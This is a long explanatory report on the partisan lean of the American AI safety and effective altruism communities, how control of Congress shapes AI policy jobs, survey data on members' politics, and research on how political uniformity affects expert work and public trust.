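# Partisan balance and political diversity among people who work on AI risk policy in the United States

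## Why party matters for people who work on AI policy in Washington

AI risk policy is the part of American technology policy that deals with severe harm from advanced AI, from large-scale misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, to the loss of human control over AI systems. People who do this work in Washington draft bills, brief members of Congress, test AI models and write rules. Many of them came in through a talent pipeline of fellowships, training programmes and first jobs in policy. That pipeline draws mostly on left-leaning communities, but many of the jobs that follow go to people of one party or the other.

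In Congress, each party has its own committee staff, and the party in control has the larger one, so when control changes, one party has to cut staff and the other can hire. In the executive branch, political appointees normally leave with the administration that chose them, while career civil servants stay. Think tanks, the research institutes that publish policy proposals, often hire a party's experts when it loses power and lose them when it wins.

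The party that controls Congress can also make companies and officials answer its questions. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees, schedule the hearings and control the subpoena power in both houses, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out. *A Political Shakeup* (2026), by the law firm Akin, adds that they will also have power over the confirmation of executive branch nominees, which extends their influence to the administration. The losing party keeps some leverage, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto what passes. An adviser with contacts in only one party can therefore lose most of their access in one election, and still need the other party's support to pass anything. This is why people in the field value bipartisan credibility, meaning the trust of officials in both parties.

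Technical posts are also vulnerable to this. The small federal centre that tests AI models got a new director in April 2026 and lost that director within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story reprinted by HeadTopics. The replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information.

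### The community and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI became a major focus later, particularly for members who put protecting future generations first.

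The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders whose main aim is to reduce AI risk. It overlaps with EA, but some of its members have no interest in the rest of the EA programme. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a leading funder of the community's work. Scribner cites a reported $30 million donation from the grantmaker to OpenAI in 2017.

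### How AI policy changed hands

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. The order covered discrimination, consumer protection and workers' interests as well as catastrophic risk. Days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing models.

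Congress never voted on the order, so a later president could repeal it without Congress. Trump did so on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and his administration also ended the requirement to share test results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026). Three weeks after the repeal, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it continued to test models. In 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's new preferred term for AI. By November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS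 News' *AP sources* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 237 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to the day-after count in Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law in the first months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. His forecast used an early estimate of 56 Senate seats, four short of 60, but the later count leaves Democrats six short. The National Law Review article treats gridlock as a real possibility, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation.

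### Why many Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause

The label seems to apply more to officials than to voters. In September 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quoted the pollster David Shor's finding that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk from China. But in Washington, Axios (2024) was already calling AI regulation "a long shot" under a Republican Senate in November 2024, though it credited Senate Republicans with a better record of bipartisan AI work than the House had. There are four main accounts of how this difference arose.

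The simplest explanation for the quarrel between Trump officials and the effective altruism (EA) community is the community's politics. Recent attacks on EA show that its politics make it an easy target, but they are poor evidence that its politics started the quarrel. About 70% of EA's members place themselves on the left in the survey that Forlini cites, and Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic campaigns. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and critics circulated some EA members' views on open borders and gender. But these attacks came nearly two years after the 2024 election, and officials objected mostly to the prediction of catastrophe and the call to slow down.

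A second explanation for the partisan divide is timing. ChatGPT came out under a Democratic president, advocates took their proposals to the people in office, and the Biden administration adopted some of them. On this account, opposing the proposals then became part of opposing Biden. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, suggested something similar in *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, a December 2024 interview that he and the journalist Timothy Lee conducted with a well-connected conservative academic. Ball thought that people worried about existential risk would have had just as much influence over a Republican administration, had one been in power at the time. If he is right, the community's own political leanings mattered less than which party held the White House when ChatGPT came out. But he was guessing about something that never happened,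 and a left-leaning network may well have found it easier to get Democrats to listen.

One reply to the calendar account is that Republican opposition to Biden's policies was weak and reversible, because Republicans disliked regulation in general and wanted to be seen rejecting Biden but had no settled objection to reducing catastrophic risk. Some advocates who lobbied Republican offices in 2025 came away with that impression, though they had reasons to hope it was true. Better evidence came in 2026. Before the midterms, the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In the House, a Republican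 and a Democrat jointly filed a bill to let the Homeland Security secretary shut AI products down. In June, Trump's Commerce Department issued a national-security directive that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

Many Republicans will support strong measures if they aren't associated with Biden. This applies more to Congress than to the White House. Scribner reports that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax in September, the same month that senators were negotiating.

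Ball has also made the fullest case that Republican opposition to AI safety comes from confusing it with other disputes. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay he wrote in Hyperdimensional just after the 2024 election, examines the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. He found long passages on systemic bias, along with advice to consult environmental and advocacy groups about equity and the planet. Other Biden documents cited the framework, and some state bills treated it as a minimum standard for compliance. In his view, Republicans who took AI safety for a progressive cultural cause, or for another round of "big tech censorship", were "not wholly wrong". He thought this impression had already turned a large part of the party against AI safety, and that some Republicans wanted to close the institute as a result.

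Jon Askonas, the academic in the Lee interview, described the same thing from the Republican side. Asked what a senior policymaker such as Vance would list as the top AI threats, he put China first, then censorship, then the economy, with anything called AI safety some way below those. He also thought the strongest motive for lawmakers on the right was regret over the social media era.

Documents from the period support this account. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. It did not mention effective altruism or extinction. Ball's reading still needs a correction, because Congress ordered the NIST framework in a defence bill passed in the last weeks of Trump's first term, so the project did not begin under Biden. The censorship complaint has also outlasted the documents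 that prompted it. In November 2026 David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, predicted in remarks reprinted by Freedom Bunker that Democrats would use the approval of new models to build "a surveillance and censorship state".

Sacks is also a central figure in the account that blames industry lobbying. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes a durable alliance of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley. The alliance goes back at least to 2024, when, according to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Biden officials told him that only a few companies would be allowed to build advanced AI. Askonas named this as one of the reasons Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. In May 2025 large technology companies used their influence with the administration to promote a ten-year ban on state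 AI regulation, according to a Politico investigation summarised in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz then each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

Several facts suggest that lobbying is not the whole explanation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the ban on state AI laws. Leading the Future has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, which would be odd if it aimed to make AI safety a partisan issue. The industry is also divided, with Anthropic giving about $40 million to pro-regulation groups, according to ynet. Lobbying probably explains much of White House policy in 2025 and 2026, but it explains less well why Republicans with no ties to venture capital had come to distrust the term "AI safety" by 2024.

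Judging by the dates, the tie to Biden and the mixing of safety with bias and censorship probably came first, and industry influence and attacks on EA reinforced a label that already existed. This order is a judgement, and it affects which responses make sense. Sponsors from both parties would help counter the association with Biden, and narrower proposals would help ease the suspicion of censorship. Hiring more conservatives would most directly address the complaint about who works in the field, but it would do little about the industry's money.

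### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about the field tend to conflate three claims: that the AI safety community leans left, that the staff it places in government lean left, and that its advice is biased.

A survey can settle whether the community leans left if it reaches the right people. A survey of EA members is only a rough guide to the politics of AI policy staff in Washington, because many EA members live outside the United States and do not work on AI.

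Determining whether placements lean left requires records of who went to which office, which party ran that office, and how many jobs each party had to offer at the time. Placements may not reflect the community's own politics, because a fellowship could select for balance within a mostly left-leaning community, or only one party's offices might agree to take fellows from an evenly divided one.

Neither fact would show that the advice is biased, since a Democrat can write a sound memo on chip exports for a Republican senator. A staff with equal numbers from each party can also share the same mistaken belief about how fast AI will advance. Detecting bias requires examining the advice itself, for instance by checking whether forecasts consistently miss in the same direction, or whether conservatives with the same technical knowledge reach different recommendations.

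The dispute over outside evaluators in autumn 2026 shows how easily the claims merge. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026) reports that critics had attacked some of these organisations, which test AI models independently of the developers, for close ties to effective altruism. Sacks singled out METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. He said it was too close to Anthropic to count as independent and argued that professional auditors should do such work. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report. Close ties to a movement or a company are a fair reason to check an evaluator's results, which in METR's case would mean running its tests again and comparing the numbers.

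## What surveys show about the politics of AI safety communities

In surveys of effective altruists and of AI safety researchers, almost nobody in either group identifies as conservative. The share on the left varies more from survey to survey.

### The EA Survey

The longest series of results comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The politics question lets people place themselves on the left, centre-left, centre, centre-right or right, or choose "libertarian" or "other". In 2022, 3,567 people completed the survey. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 76.6% of respondents placed themselves on the left (36.8%) or centre-left (39.8%), and 2.9% on the right or centre-right.

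The next wave, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents, of whom 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, 11.9% chose the centre and 7.3% chose libertarian. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning respondents fell from about 26 to 1 in 2022 to about 16 to 1 in 2024.

EA has no membership list, so the survey team cannot check how well its respondents represent the movement. The team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer, which could make the movement look more concerned about AI risk than it is. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a February 2026 article based on the 2024 wave, reports that highly engaged respondents rate AI risk as a higher priority than less engaged ones do.

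### AE Studio's survey of researchers

AE Studio, a technology company that does some AI safety research and later made the case for AI safety to Republicans, ran two surveys in the spring of 2024. One was for technical alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 responses from this group. The other survey drew about 250 effective altruists. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

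About 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists described themselves as progressive to some extent. Four alignment researchers (about 3%) and two effective altruists described themselves as conservative, together less than 2% of all respondents.

Respondents who were not conservative were not necessarily left-wing. Respondents could write in their own label, and AE Studio grouped the many unusual answers under "Other". The alignment researchers scored higher than the effective altruists on a measure of how much they value liberty, and both groups scored low on traditionalism. The alignment researchers therefore seem less left-leaning than effective altruists in general, but the people who make up the difference are mostly centrists, libertarians and people who wrote in their own labels.

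One reader who quit the survey partway through expected the alignment sample to be mainly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year, and listed their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. That is a fair answer to the charge that the respondents were hobbyists, but the sample was so small that four more conservatives would have doubled their share.

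The EA sample has a different bias. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio said the sample was almost entirely highly engaged people, because the survey had asked for those who spend more than five hours a week on a specific cause. This may be why the sample contained even fewer conservatives than the EA Survey did, but it had only two, so the difference could also be due to chance.

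### How far this is from the American public

YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* is a useful baseline. Between 18 November and 23 December 2024, the pollster asked 3,288 adult US citizens, "In general, how would you describe your own political viewpoint?" Respondents could choose one of seven positions from far left to far right, or "not sure". Of the respondents, 26% chose a position on the left (6% far left, 11% left and 9% centre-left) and 34% chose one on the right (11% centre-right, 16% right and 7% far right). Another 24% chose the centre and 15% were not sure.

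| Group | Respondents | Left | Right | Left-leaning people per right-leaning person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EA Survey 2022* | 3,567 | 76.6% | 2.9% | 26 |
| EA Survey, 2024 wave | 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% | 16 |
| AE Studio, effective altruists | about 250 | about 80% | under 1% | about 100 |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers | about 125 | about 55% | about 3% | about 17 |
| YouGov, all US adult citizens | 3,288 | 26% | 34% | 0.8 |
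| YouGov, aged 18 to 29 | 791 | 28% | 21% | 1.3 |
| YouGov, Harris voters | 1,370 | 61% | 10% | 6 |

The ratios are calculated from the published percentages, and for AE Studio "left" and "right" mean progressive and conservative. As a group, EA Survey respondents describe themselves as further left than Americans who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 do.

The comparison is loose. YouGov weighted its panel to match the adult population, while the EA and AE Studio respondents selected themselves. YouGov also offered no libertarian option, so libertarians had to pick a point on the scale or say "not sure". Moving every libertarian in the 2024 EA Survey to the right would cut the left-to-right ratio from 16 to about 6, the same as among Harris voters. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the ratio depends on how libertarians, who fit neither side well, are classified.

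Including respondents from other countries does not seem to inflate the leftward lean among effective altruists. Most of them live outside the United States, and the meaning of "left" varies by country. One Dutch reader of the 2022 results found it odd to call US Democrats left-wing at all. But among American respondents that year, 77% leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1, which is more lopsided than the worldwide figure. The answers also varied little between countries. In each of the countries with the most respondents, at least roughly 35% chose "left".

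### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The share of respondents on the left fell by more than six percentage points between the two waves, and the number of respondents fell by about 40%. One reader suspected that the two drops were connected, and that few people had changed their minds but many left-wingers had quit the movement after its recent scandals.

The survey team could test this because just over 90% of respondents in each wave had logged in or given an email address, so it could look for the same people in both. It then examined who from 2022 was missing in 2024 and how the people who answered both times had changed.

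People who chose "left" in 2022 were only slightly more likely to be missing from the 2024 survey (77%) than those who chose centre-left (73%) or centre (74%). Of the 228 people on the left who answered again, 154 still chose "left" and 61 moved to the centre-left. Of the 292 people who began on the centre-left, 32 moved to the centre and only 7 moved to the left. Much of the shift therefore came from people who answered both surveys and described themselves as more moderate in the second. Another reader pointed out that the 2022 figure was unusually high compared with earlier surveys, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

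Right-leaning respondents in the 2022 data were the most likely to be missing two years later (85% of the centre-right and 83% of the right). This is the only evidence here that the movement has trouble keeping conservatives, and it is weak. The two groups had 79 members in total, of whom 67 were missing. If they had dropped out at the same rate as left-leaning respondents, about 59 would have been missing. The difference is about eight people, some of whom may just have skipped the survey or changed their email address.

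The right-leaning share rose even though right-leaning people were dropping out faster, probably because new people arrived. The 2024 figure of 4.5% represents roughly 80 to 95 people. Only 12 right-leaning respondents from 2022 took the survey again, and six more had moved from the left or centre. Most of the rest must be people the team could not match to the 2022 survey, and many of them are presumably new respondents. If so, the movement has recently been better at attracting conservatives than at keeping them, though it had very few to begin with.

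### Why the community leans left

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who placed himself on the libertarian centre-right, started the argument in the comments on *EA Survey 2022*. He thought the political imbalance was at least as big a problem as the imbalance between men and women. If the imbalance were one of race or sex, he wrote, many people would take it as evidence of discrimination and want to fix it. He listed explanations he had heard from other members, such as that liberals are more altruistic, more secular or more concerned about distant strangers, and granted that each had some truth in it. But he could also imagine a history in which socially conservative libertarians, tired of ineffective government programmes, had founded the movement and it leaned the other way.

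Miller's analogy exposes a double standard, but a lopsided group is weak evidence of discrimination in either case. People may never have heard of the movement, or may not have been interested in it. The survey team made the same point in reply and suggested experiments in which conservatives and liberals would read different descriptions of EA.

Another commenter called the lean "an artifact". On this view, the survey reflects the habits of educated urban professionals, who call themselves left or centre-left to show which group they belong to but actually believe in a technocratic liberalism that moderate Republicans of an earlier generation would have recognised. This may well describe the 39.8% who chose "centre-left", but it is a weaker explanation for the 36.8% who chose "left" when "centre-left" was also an option.

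Age, the most obvious explanation for the lean to the left, seems to account for little of it. The median respondent in 2024 was 31. The survey team cited American polls in which about 34% of people aged 18 to 29 called themselves liberal and 23% conservative, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, compared with 37 to 1 among American effective altruists. YouGov's figures weaken the age explanation further, because respondents aged 30 to 44 leaned slightly to the right, with 33% conservative and 27% liberal.

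The team tested education in the same way. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, 36% were liberal and 27% conservative, again a modest lean. The team acknowledged that elite universities are further left, but doubted that this mattered much because 61.3% of respondents in 2022 had attended universities outside the world's top 250. That argument looks weaker now, because almost 80% of respondents who named a university in the 2024 wave had attended one in the top 200. The movement cannot have changed that much in two years, so the team probably counted differently, and the elite-university explanation should be reconsidered.

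The team also reported that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. Even if the effects of youth, postgraduate education and exposure were independent, multiplying them would give a ratio of Democrats to Republicans of only about 4 to 1. The effects overlap, so the true ratio is lower, and these factors leave most of the lean among American members unexplained.

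Religion may explain some of the remaining leftward lean. In 2022 almost 80% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and secular Americans are well to the left of religious ones. The lean may also sustain itself, as one commenter argued, because people prefer groups that include others like them. If so, the imbalance would persist even if its original causes were gone and nobody discriminated.

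Some of these explanations apply to EA more than to AI safety. Several commenters thought conservatives were put off by EA's concern for foreigners, animals and future people over family and neighbours. But one of them noted that an AI catastrophe would harm a person's own family and nation as much as anyone else's, and conservatives may already be more suspicious of large technology companies. If so, AI safety could draw on a wider range of people than EA does, and its present politics are due in large part to where it first recruited. The AE Studio results fit this only partly. Alignment researchers were less progressive than effective altruists, but conservatives were nearly as rare among them.

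### From the community to the people in policy jobs

Donation records are another measure of political leanings, including those of some people who work on policy. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The largest sums went to two Democratic candidates for Congress: Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's. Staff at Coefficient Giving (Transformer's main donor), the research group Redwood Research and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours also gave to them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 45 Anthropic employees and 16 OpenAI employees among Bores's donors up to June 2026.

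Transformer's later tally of donations by Anthropic employees lists seven candidates, all Democrats, who received about $780,000 in total. These donations may reflect support for the candidates' work on AI laws rather than party loyalty. Bores and Wiener wrote the state laws that these donors cared about, and Bores was running in a primary, where a donation helps one Democrat against another. The tally covers only selected recipients, so it doesn't show the full split by party. It also includes about $105,000 for a Republican super PAC that favours AI safety and $100,000 for its Democratic counterpart. One researcher, Jan Leike, gave $100,000 to each.

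The donation records are least informative about people who work on policy. Several Anthropic employees who listed their occupation as public policy appear in the tally as donors to AnthroPAC, a staff-funded committee that was expected to support candidates from both parties, so these donations don't indicate the donors' own party.

The EA Survey gives a rough idea of how many conservatives the community could supply for policy work. In 2024, 12.8% of highly engaged respondents and 7.2% of less engaged ones named government and policy as their main career strategy, which amounts to between 150 and 270 people. If right-leaning respondents chose policy at the same rate as everyone else, the whole sample would include between 7 and 12 right-leaning people pursuing policy careers, some of them living outside the United States.

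The survey does not reach everyone, so the real number of conservatives in the community is higher, but it is unlikely to be large. A fellowship that wants to place conservatives in Republican offices has to find most of them outside the community.

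## How political uniformity affects expert communities

Finding conservatives outside the AI safety community takes money and effort, and how much it helps depends on how political uniformity affects a group of experts. They may do worse work because nobody looks for the mistakes they share, or they may do good work that the other party ignores. Researchers have studied both possibilities in other expert groups, mostly academics. The evidence that uniformity leads to worse work is thin and disputed. The evidence that it reduces trust is stronger, but it mostly concerns what experts do in public rather than how they vote.

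### How shared politics could distort expert work

The best-known argument that political uniformity lowers the quality of research comes from social psychology. In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) cited surveys in which 84% of academic psychologists called themselves liberal and 8% conservative, and argued that this imbalance weakens the field's research.

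Political values can enter a study through its definitions. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a 2010 paper on the "denial of environmental realities", which counted doubt that a major environmental catastrophe was coming soon as denial. They argued that a vague prediction is not a fact, so doubting it cannot be denial. A colleague who shared the doubt would probably have objected to the label before publication. A researcher surveying people about AI could easily make the same mistake by scoring doubt about catastrophe as ignorance of the subject.

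Shared values can also steer researchers away from questions with unwelcome answers, and lead them to describe both liberals and conservatives inaccurately. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because people check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Conservatives do this as much as liberals, so adding them to a field would not make its individual members fairer, but it would mean that someone has a motive to check each result. Pooling the views of a hundred experts cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

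Duarte and colleagues thought that uniformity did not threaten individual studies in many, perhaps most, areas of social psychology. They expected trouble mainly on subjects such as race, gender, inequality and the environment, and in research on conservatives themselves. They did not think most studies were wrong even there, but they worried that the field as a whole might fail to converge on the truth if hardly anyone framed the questions differently. None of the six authors was a conservative, which is mild evidence that members of a lopsided field can notice its blind spots without outside help.

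The article drew 33 published commentaries. Most were supportive, according to the authors' summary on the website of Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of views in universities. But the commentators raised doubts about how easily the field could change, and the authors accepted the point in the title of their reply, *It may be harder than we thought* (Crawford, Duarte and colleagues, 2015). Support from colleagues suggests that the argument is plausible, but researchers would have to test the work itself to find out whether it is right.

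### Does slanted research replicate less often?

If liberal values were weakening psychology's methods, findings that favour liberal views should fail more often when other researchers repeat the studies. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, using 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had tried to replicate, with 1,331,413 participants across the replications. Psychology doctoral students and an online sample of US residents rated each article's political slant. Both groups included people from across the political spectrum.

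The research team says in Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* that it set its analysis plan in advance and included scientists who expected different results. One member, Jarret Crawford, also co-wrote the 2015 article.

Liberal findings replicated about as well as conservative ones. Articles with a stronger slant in either direction were less likely to replicate, by 34% when the doctoral students rated the slant but only 6% when the public did, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The effect is not well established because its size depends so much on who rated the slant, and the team called the evidence preliminary.

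This result counts against the simplest version of the quality argument, in which a liberal field produces unreliable liberal findings. It is much weaker evidence about the mechanisms that Duarte and colleagues described, because a scale that mislabels doubt as denial can still give consistent results, and replication studies don't cover questions that researchers never asked. The 194 articles were also those with replication data available, so they may not represent the field. The team also found, as PsyPost reported, that the political lean of psychologists is not closely tied to the lean of what they publish. This matters for AI policy because it means that a survey of a community's politics is a poor substitute for reading its work.

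### Do politically mixed teams do better work?

Wikipedia allows a more direct comparison, because its articles have many editors and some groups of editors are far more politically mixed than others. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017 preprint, published in a journal in 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied about 232,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and on American conservatism. They measured the polarisation of each article's team of editors by the variance of their scores, and used a machine-learning model to grade the article's quality on Wikipedia's six-step scale.

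More polarised teams produced better articles, after accounting for article length, the number of edits and editors, and other factors. A one-unit rise in the variance of editors' political leanings multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science. Articles whose editors leaned left or right on average scored worse.

The figure for political articles is large because it reflects a very large change, a one-unit rise in variance. On this scale, the variance can reach 1 only if half of a team is at each extreme, and it was 0.04 across all editors of political articles. If the model used the raw variance, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds of a higher grade by about 12% for political articles and 3% for science articles.

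The measure of editors' politics was also noisy. Shi and colleagues checked it with a survey, but the key comparison used only 28 people and found a correlation of 0.35 with self-reported party. Editors also choose what to edit, so a good article may attract people from both sides rather than result from their arguments.

The articles' discussion pages give some idea of how mixed teams might do better. More polarised teams argued at greater length but with less hostility, and over a narrower range of subjects. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. An office or think tank that hires people from both parties but has no agreed way to settle disputes may not see the same benefit.

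### The dispute over immigration research

The most closely contested study is Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). It reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Before starting, each researcher had answered whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate.

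The three groups' average estimates were close together (0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderates and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams), but the extremes differed more. Anti-immigration teams found a statistically significant negative effect of immigration on support in 11.9% of their estimates, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams.

After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. They traced about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five design choices, such as which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants in a country or only each year's arrivals.

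The result depends on how the analysis groups teams by discipline. It compares teams only with others in the same disciplinary category, so a team alone in its category adds nothing to the estimate. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found that the coding of disciplines had in effect removed four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When those teams were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error false and saw no reason to correct their conclusions.

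Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their model and found an effect in 88% of them, at a lenient threshold for significance. Their critics ran 84 versions and found no effect in 81, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with the critics. Borjas and Breznau recombined the choices in their own paper, while the critics changed how disciplines were coded and how teams were weighted. A reader of the post raised the more basic problem that it isn't clear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

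The study is weak evidence that ideology biases research. Its main effect appears only after a disputed adjustment, and it describes its evidence as exploratory. But the data included only nine anti-immigration teams and could easily have missed a real effect, so the critics have not shown that researchers are unbiased either.

One finding doesn't depend on the disputed coding. Researchers in the experiment graded one another's methods without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. Moderate teams received the best average score (0.35, in standardised units), ahead of anti-immigration teams (0.03) and pro-immigration teams (−0.33). Reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, but there was also some hint in the psychology replications that strong commitment in either direction goes with weaker work.

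Peer review experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers assign the conclusions at random. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that were identical except for the ending, where student activists who had occupied a campus building had either better or worse well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher ratings to the version favouring the activists. In a similar experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

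These experiments show that reviewers' politics can affect how they judge a study's methods. Such biases would partly offset each other in a politically mixed group, but in a uniform group they would add up, and papers whose conclusions suit the group's politics would get an easier review. The experiments don't show how often this changes what a field believes.

### What partisanship costs in trust

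A uniform group can also lose influence without making any mistakes. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports a preregistered online experiment conducted in summer 2021 with 4,260 American participants. Half read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design.

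The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. The first drop was more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters in the control group. When participants could choose where to read about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature* articles, and the endorsement cut that share by 14.2 percentage points. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's mind about either candidate.

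The endorsement had a much smaller effect on trust in scientists in general. Reading about it lowered Trump supporters' trust that US scientists were well informed by 0.13 standard deviations, but Trump supporters who had not read about it were already 0.76 standard deviations below Biden supporters on that question. One journal's endorsement therefore explains little of the wider distrust, although many such acts might add up.

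Zhang tested a public act by an institution, not the political make-up of its staff. The study also cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for a policy lost little or no credibility. Together, the two experiments suggest that an AI safety group risks less by campaigning for a testing law than by backing a party's candidate. Personal donations fall somewhere in between. Anthropic employees' donations to Democratic candidates are public, and opponents can present them as the company's politics, but no experiment cited here measures how much harm that does.

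The endorsement lowered trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had not expected it as among those who were sure it had happened. Republican officials who already assume that AI safety is a Democratic cause may therefore have lowered their trust, and further evidence of the field's political lean may not lower it much more. The field could still lose the trust of people who have not yet formed a view. Zhang did not test whether trust recovers when an institution becomes more balanced, which is what a programme to recruit conservatives would most need to know.

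### How the parties use research

People in Washington show a similar divide. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) surveyed roughly 3,500 congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and others involved in policy for *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*. They found that 96% of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. The gap was wider for complete trust (44.1% against 9.9%). Republicans in this group trusted scientists more than Republican voters did, so an adviser would probably meet less distrust in a Republican office than polls of the public suggest.

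The same authors analysed 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear ideology, published between 1995 and 2021. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the following two-year Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so if that pattern holds, committees should cite more research after Democrats take control in January.

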